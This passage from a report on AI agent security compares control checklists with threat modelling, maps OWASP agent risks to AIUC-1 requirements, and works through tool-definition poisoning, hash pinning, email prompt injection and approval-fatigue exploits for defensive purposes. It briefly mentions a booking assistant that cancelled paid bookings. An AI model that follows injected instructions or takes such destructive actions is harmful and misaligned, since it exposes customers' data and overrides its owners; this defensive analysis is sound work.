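The best framework also depended on the stage of work. OWASP's list for agents scored highest overall and for the design phase, but a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office scored highest for development and operation. An organisation that chose its list by overall score might have good guidance during design but worse guidance once the agents were running.

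Several of the threats concern human approval. For example, a screen may ask somebody to approve "Update customer record" without showing that the agent is about to change a live database directly. With several agents, approving one agent's plan may also trigger actions by others that never appear on the screen. If the system asks too often, people start to approve everything. If it automatically approves requests left unanswered for two hours, an attacker can submit one on a Friday evening. In all these cases, an assessor could still truthfully record that a person approves risky actions.

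These scores apply to more than checklists, because the guidance that Nguyen and colleagues describe includes MITRE ATLAS. An analyst who takes every attack step from a catalogue like this may miss much the same problems as an assessor using a checklist.

### Cost, skill and disagreement

Both Stevens studies include New York City Cyber Command, which gives a rough idea of how much staff time each method takes in the same organisation. The threat modelling took each of the 25 participants two hours, or about 50 hours in total. That excludes their surveys and the instructor's work, which included four days of observing staff at work. The audit against the tax standard brought in three auditors, and the compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for it.

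This doesn't make threat modelling better value. The audit covered a standard with hundreds of controls, and organisations that don't comply can lose access to the tax data. The threat modelling produced quick plans, and over a third of them were too vague to use. Neither figure includes the cost of fixing anything. The comparison suggests that an organisation already paying for an audit could add a short threat-modelling exercise at very little extra cost. Another organisation in the compliance study had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance alone.

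Threat modelling may also require less expertise than people assume. None of the New York participants had used it before, and the researchers found no significant advantage for any job, level of education or amount of experience. But 25 people are too few to rule out a moderate advantage, and they were all analysing work they knew well. They also had trouble with the vocabulary, and a month later only 13 of the 25 could pick out a "critical capability" from three possible answers.

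Analysts with different jobs chose different assets as the most important. Of the 18 technicians, 16 chose a digital security tool, such as a firewall, while most of the support staff chose something like funding, policies or relationships. These answers don't contradict one another, because each person was analysing their own role. But if only technicians had taken part, the city might have learned much less about its dependence on personal relationships.

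A fixed text makes it easier to agree on what the problems are. The researchers who examined the three standards measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored between 0.797 and 0.815, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as high. They agreed less with the two New York officials on risk. The two groups gave similar severity ratings, but the researchers thought the problems significantly more likely to occur. One official admitted that knowing about the city's current projects made it hard to judge the standard by its text alone. Similar disagreements could affect methods like MATRA, where likelihood often decides which scenario comes first.

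The technique threat modellers use can also affect what they find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study that wasn't about AI. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who left risk until the end finished early and found more threats of medium and low priority, so a manager who only counted threats could easily choose the wrong technique.

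Comparing these studies can't show whether checklists or threat modelling works better, because the studies count different things. New York's 147 measures are proposals, the 148 problems in the standards are flaws in a text, and NVIDIA's four are categories of failure. None of the studies gave the same AI agent to two similar teams, one with a checklist and one with a threat-modelling method, and compared what they found in the same amount of time. Stevens and colleagues call for comparisons in real organisations, since the earlier experiments they review compared threat-modelling methods with each other, mostly with students or in classrooms.

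Such a trial would be hard to make fair. The organisers would need an agent with known weaknesses so that they could count what each team missed. Taking those weaknesses from a published list would favour the team with the checklist, while inventing new combinations of permitted actions would favour the threat-modelling team. The organisers could instead use an agent that a company had already deployed and have a red team look for anything both teams had overlooked, but nobody would know how many weaknesses the red team had also missed.

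## How are attack routes and control lists joined?

An organisation can use both threat modelling and a control checklist, and connect their results with a mapping, a table that pairs each attack technique with the controls that work against it. The table shows which attacks the organisation has no control against, and which would become easier if it removed a particular control. A control with no matching technique isn't necessarily useless, since it may protect against floods or honest mistakes.

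### From MITRE's threats to NIST's controls

US federal agencies choose controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, which had no edition for AI in April 2025. That month, MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) matched controls from SP 800-53 with threats to AI systems, based on MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of threats.

They divide an AI system into four elements: the environment (network, computing and storage), the platform (the operating system, application and AI software), the model, and the data used to train and tune the model. Their tables show which controls address each threat in each element. The same control often needs different checks in different elements. For example, restricting access might mean limiting who can log in to a server for the environment, and limiting who can add training examples for the data.

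They wrote special guidance partly because a model can absorb sensitive information. If the shop trained a model further on its customers' emails, the model might later reveal parts of them, so the shop would have to protect the model as carefully as the emails. An assessor used to ordinary software might see nothing wrong with a developer copying that model to a less secure test computer.

Kressel and colleagues add to only three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. They also supply interview questions, so assessors can otherwise work much as before. They discuss residual risk too, which remains once the controls are in place and which the organisation has to accept, insure against or manage in some other way. An ordinary checklist has no column for residual risk, so a reader can easily assume that a control marked "met"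 has removed the risk entirely.

The mapping covers many but not all ATLAS techniques. It also came out five months before MITRE added a set of techniques for attacks on agents. Anyone using the April 2025 edition to assess the shop's assistant would have to choose controls for those techniques themselves.

### The crosswalk from OWASP's risks to AIUC-1

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) is a crosswalk, or mapping, between OWASP's ten risks for agents and the requirements of AIUC-1, the standard that the shop's auditor used. One part lists the risks that each requirement addresses, and the other lists the requirements that apply to each risk.

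According to Schneider, OWASP labels each pairing of a risk and a requirement "primary" if the requirement directly mitigates the core of the risk and "secondary" if it only supports other controls. A requirement can be primary for one risk and secondary for another. Logging is primary for memory poisoning, which is invisible without a log, but secondary for goal hijack, where preventing the attack matters more. OWASP also warns that the crosswalk "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

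Requirement B006 in the shop's certificate, on preventing unauthorised actions, is a primary match for six of the ten risks. The shop could therefore write "B006" beside all six, including goal hijack. But it could meet that requirement and still leak a stranger's address.

OWASP also looked for controls that its own advice called for and that AIUC-1 lacked or only partly covered. It found eight such gaps in May. Schneider compared them with the version of AIUC-1 released in July. In the table, "required" and "optional" stand for what AIUC-1 calls core and supplemental:

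| Gap in May 2026 | What AIUC-1 had by July | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure messages between agents | Agents prove their identity to each other (required); signed messages (optional) | Protection against someone resending an old message |
| Agent identity and containment | A verifiable identity for each agent (optional) | Kill switches and containment of a running agent |
| Containing failures that spread | Rate limits and cut-offs on tool calls (required) | Separation of the part that plans from the part that acts |
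| Registering and logging tools | A register of permitted MCP servers and a log of each call (required) | Checks that a tool does what it advertises |
| Proof of where components come from | Code signing and checks for altered tool definitions (optional) | Signed tool descriptions and version control for prompts |
| Monitoring inside the running agent | Monitoring of its actions (required); sandboxing (optional) | None named, though coverage is partial |
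| Waste of resources and money | Quotas for each tool (required) | Alerts for abnormal spending |
| Fixed formats for inputs and outputs | Checks on outputs (required) and on what passes to and from tools (optional) | Fixed formats between the agent and its model |

The first four had no requirement of their own in May, and the other four needed an existing one to be extended. Most of the eight concern what passes between parts of a system, where a list applied to one part at a time is weakest. Some matter little to the shop, which has only one agent. The missing kill switch requirement does matter, and the shop could take one from the guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA.

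### Following one technique through the mapping

Suppose the shop gives its assistant a parcel-tracking tool from another company. The tool comes with a definition, a text that describes what the tool does and what information the model should supply. Because the model reads this text, whoever controls the tool can influence the model through it. An attacker could wait until the shop has approved the tool, then change the definition so that the model also supplies the customer's address and past orders.

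In OWASP's list this is a supply chain risk. The crosswalk maps it to three primary requirements: protecting the environment the agent runs in, vetting suppliers and monitoring third parties' access. Schneider points out that the requirement on vetting suppliers concerns companies that provide models. The shop may reasonably extend it to tool authors, as long as it writes down why.

None of the three specifically covers changes to a definition after approval, which a control called pinning detects. When the shop approves the tool, the shop's software computes a hash of the definition, a short value that changes if anyone alters the text. The software computes the hash again before every call and refuses the call if the two hashes differ. In May, pinning was part of the gap on where components come from. Since July it has been an optional item under B006, so an auditor won't ask for it unless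 the shop opts in.

A simple test is to change one word of the definition on a copy of the system and check that the software refuses the next call. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of the standard from before July, requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months, and they could include this check.

The tester should then leave the definition alone and change the tool itself. The hash stays the same, so the call goes through. Vectra AI's *AI agent security*, a page from a security vendor, reports that version 2026.07 of ATLAS splits tool poisoning into attacks on a tool's definition, on its implementation (the program behind it), and on the response it returns. Pinning addresses only the definition. If the shop's code also sends the tool nothing but a tracking number, the position is roughly this:

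| What the attacker changes | Does pinning stop the call? | What else limits the harm | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition | Yes | The tool receives only a tracking number | Somebody may approve the new definition without reading it |
| The program behind the tool | No | The tool runs in isolation, without the shop's passwords | The tool can misuse the tracking numbers |
| The response | No | The lookup limit still protects other customers' orders | The customer may receive false news about a parcel |

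The owner might accept the last risk, since a customer whose parcel hasn't arrived will soon complain. If so, the record should include that decision beside the control.

### One practitioner's workflow

Schneider's method for reviewing agents joins the two kinds of assessment in eight steps:

1. Map the system onto five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and communication between agents.
2. List every way an attacker could introduce content in each zone.
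3. Follow realistic attacks from one zone to the next.
4. Draw attack trees for the most serious ones.
5. Label each step in a tree with the matching OWASP risk.
6. Use the crosswalk to find candidate requirements, then choose a control that blocks the step.
7. Ask what happens if each control fails, is set up wrongly, or faces an attacker who knows about it.
8. Check each type of session for the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, then look for parts of the system that the analysis missed.

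He chooses controls before the seventh step so that the reviewers can attack them. He wants at least two independent controls for the most serious steps in a tree.

To keep an attacker's goal specific, he writes it as a sentence that states who wants what, and why. For the shop, this could be "As a dishonest customer, I want the assistant to look up my neighbour's order, so that I learn when her parcel will arrive." If nobody can name a person or an agent who would want the outcome, he suspects it is a worry rather than a threat. This test would exclude accidents, so the shop would need to consider those separately.

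When no requirement calls for a control, Schneider records the attack step that justifies it. Otherwise, a colleague who later trims the controls to match the standard may delete a control such as pinning because no auditor asked for it. He treats the attack tree as the main record and derives the audit evidence from it.

Schneider, a consultant, sells assessments based on this workflow. He draws on his own reviews and doesn't compare the results with another method's.

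### When a catalogue of attacks becomes a checklist

A team can also misuse a mapping by counting its entries. Many security teams chart the ATT&CK techniques and colour each one green if they have a rule to detect it. Feffer (2026), who leads detection engineering at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, asks in *Beyond the Heatmap* what "covered" means on such a chart.

Feffer's example is an intruder who creates a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a set time. The intruder can do this with a command, with a PowerShell script, from a task file, or by editing the Windows registry directly. She calls each distinct way of carrying out a technique an implementation. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, but the technique may still be green on the chart.

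She also scores the signals that a rule depends on for robustness, which is how hard they are for an attacker to avoid, and precision, which is how well they separate attacks from normal activity. At the shop, an alert for one suspicious phrase in an email would be precise but easy to avoid by rewording. An alert for every order lookup would be almost impossible to avoid, but normal activity would constantly trigger it. The check for another customer's address in a reply is harder to avoid than the first alert and more precise than the second.

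The Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied these measures to the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon. Its case study found that high technique coverage can hide both gaps in implementation coverage and Windows detections that lack robustness or precision. CISA (2024) reports that the group has entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and that it usually follows the same overall pattern but adapts its techniques to each victim. A chart of techniques could therefore match the pattern well but miss the method used on a particular network.

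The case study is about Windows, not AI agents, but a chart of ATLAS techniques could mislead in the same way. The shop might colour tool poisoning green because it has pinning, even though pinning addresses only one of the three forms.

Counting implementations doesn't completely solve the problem, because an attacker may find one that isn't in the count. Feffer's team extracted the implementations from ATT&CK and a public collection of tests, using a language model to help, so the eight in "2/8" would be the known ones.

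### Dividing the work

It makes sense to apply a short control list to every AI system and save attack-route analysis for those with the most access or the greatest potential for harm. The list takes little effort to apply, and it catches faults like those NVIDIA's red team kept finding, such as passwords that an agent can read.

A system's access is a better guide than the organisation's size to whether it needs an analysis of attack routes as well as the control list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) observes that, as agents gain tools and draw on more outside data, their attack surface extends well beyond what a single user's prompt might expose. At the shop, a program that suggests newsletter subject lines probably needs only the control list, whereas the email assistant also needs the analysis.

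The lethal trifecta can serve as a quick test for this, but it shouldn't be the only one. The booking assistant cancelled paid bookings without being exposed to any untrusted content, so an agent that can change or delete important records also deserves a closer look.

The analysts should then write what they find back into the list. For the lookup limit, the new entry might be:

- **Requirement:** the code refuses any lookup of an order that doesn't belong to the verified sender.
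- **Reason:** an instruction in an email could otherwise obtain another customer's address.
- **Evidence:** the code's responses to 20 forbidden lookups, using invented customers.
- **Check again when:** anyone changes the lookup code or the way the shop verifies senders.

A program can repeat this check every night without anyone having to rediscover the route. The tester who posed as another customer would add a second entry on how the shop verifies senders.

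The list will grow with every analysis, and people are often reluctant to delete a security requirement. Recording the reason for each requirement also makes it easier to see which ones can go. If the shop stops using the tracking tool, anyone can see that it no longer needs to pin that tool's definition.

### What a small team can borrow

A small team may have neither the skill to trace attack routes nor any intelligence about attackers. The shop's one IT person can't read a new edition of ATLAS every month. But small teams still need to consider attack routes. According to CISA, some of Volt Typhoon's victims were smaller organisations with limited security capabilities that provided critical services to larger ones.

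Shared threat models are a partial answer, because many organisations use the same products and face the same techniques. The OpenClaw community has published a draft threat model for its agent, and OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project to package simulated attacks for defenders to run, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. They plan to release the code publicly. A fixed set of attacks is only a static test, but it is a good start for an organisation that would otherwise test nothing.

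A shared threat model can't include what a particular owner has connected to the product. The shop still has to work out which text from outsiders its assistant reads, which records and tools it can use, and where its output can go. The shop's IT person can probably answer these questions without knowing much about attackers, because they are about the shop's own system.

The New York study gives this some support, because its participants were new to threat modelling. But they already defended computers for a living, and some of their plans were still too vague to use. The shop might do better to adapt a finished threat model and pay a specialist for a day to challenge it.

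### When to repeat the analysis

Some changes, such as a new model, call for more testing but usually leave the routes on the diagram as they were. A new analysis is needed when the routes themselves, or the harm at the end of them, may have changed:

- The agent starts to read a new kind of outside content, such as attachments or web pages.
- It gains a tool, a data source or wider permissions.
- It begins to remember things between sessions or to work with other agents.
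- Somebody removes a step at which a person approved its actions.
- The data it handles becomes more valuable to an attacker.
- An incident or a red-team test reveals a route that the analysis had missed.
- Researchers or attackers demonstrate a technique that fits the system.

ATLAS and AIUC-1 both change often, and a change to either can make a mapping between them out of date. Keeping the mapping current could occupy a team permanently, but the shop doesn't need to start again each time. It can compare new techniques with its list of what the assistant reads and can do, and look further only when one matches. Before an audit, it should also check that the requirement numbers in its records still exist.

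The developer adds the refund service every December, and these rules require a new analysis the first time. In later years, the shop can reuse that analysis if the assistant still reads the same kinds of email and has the same other tools.
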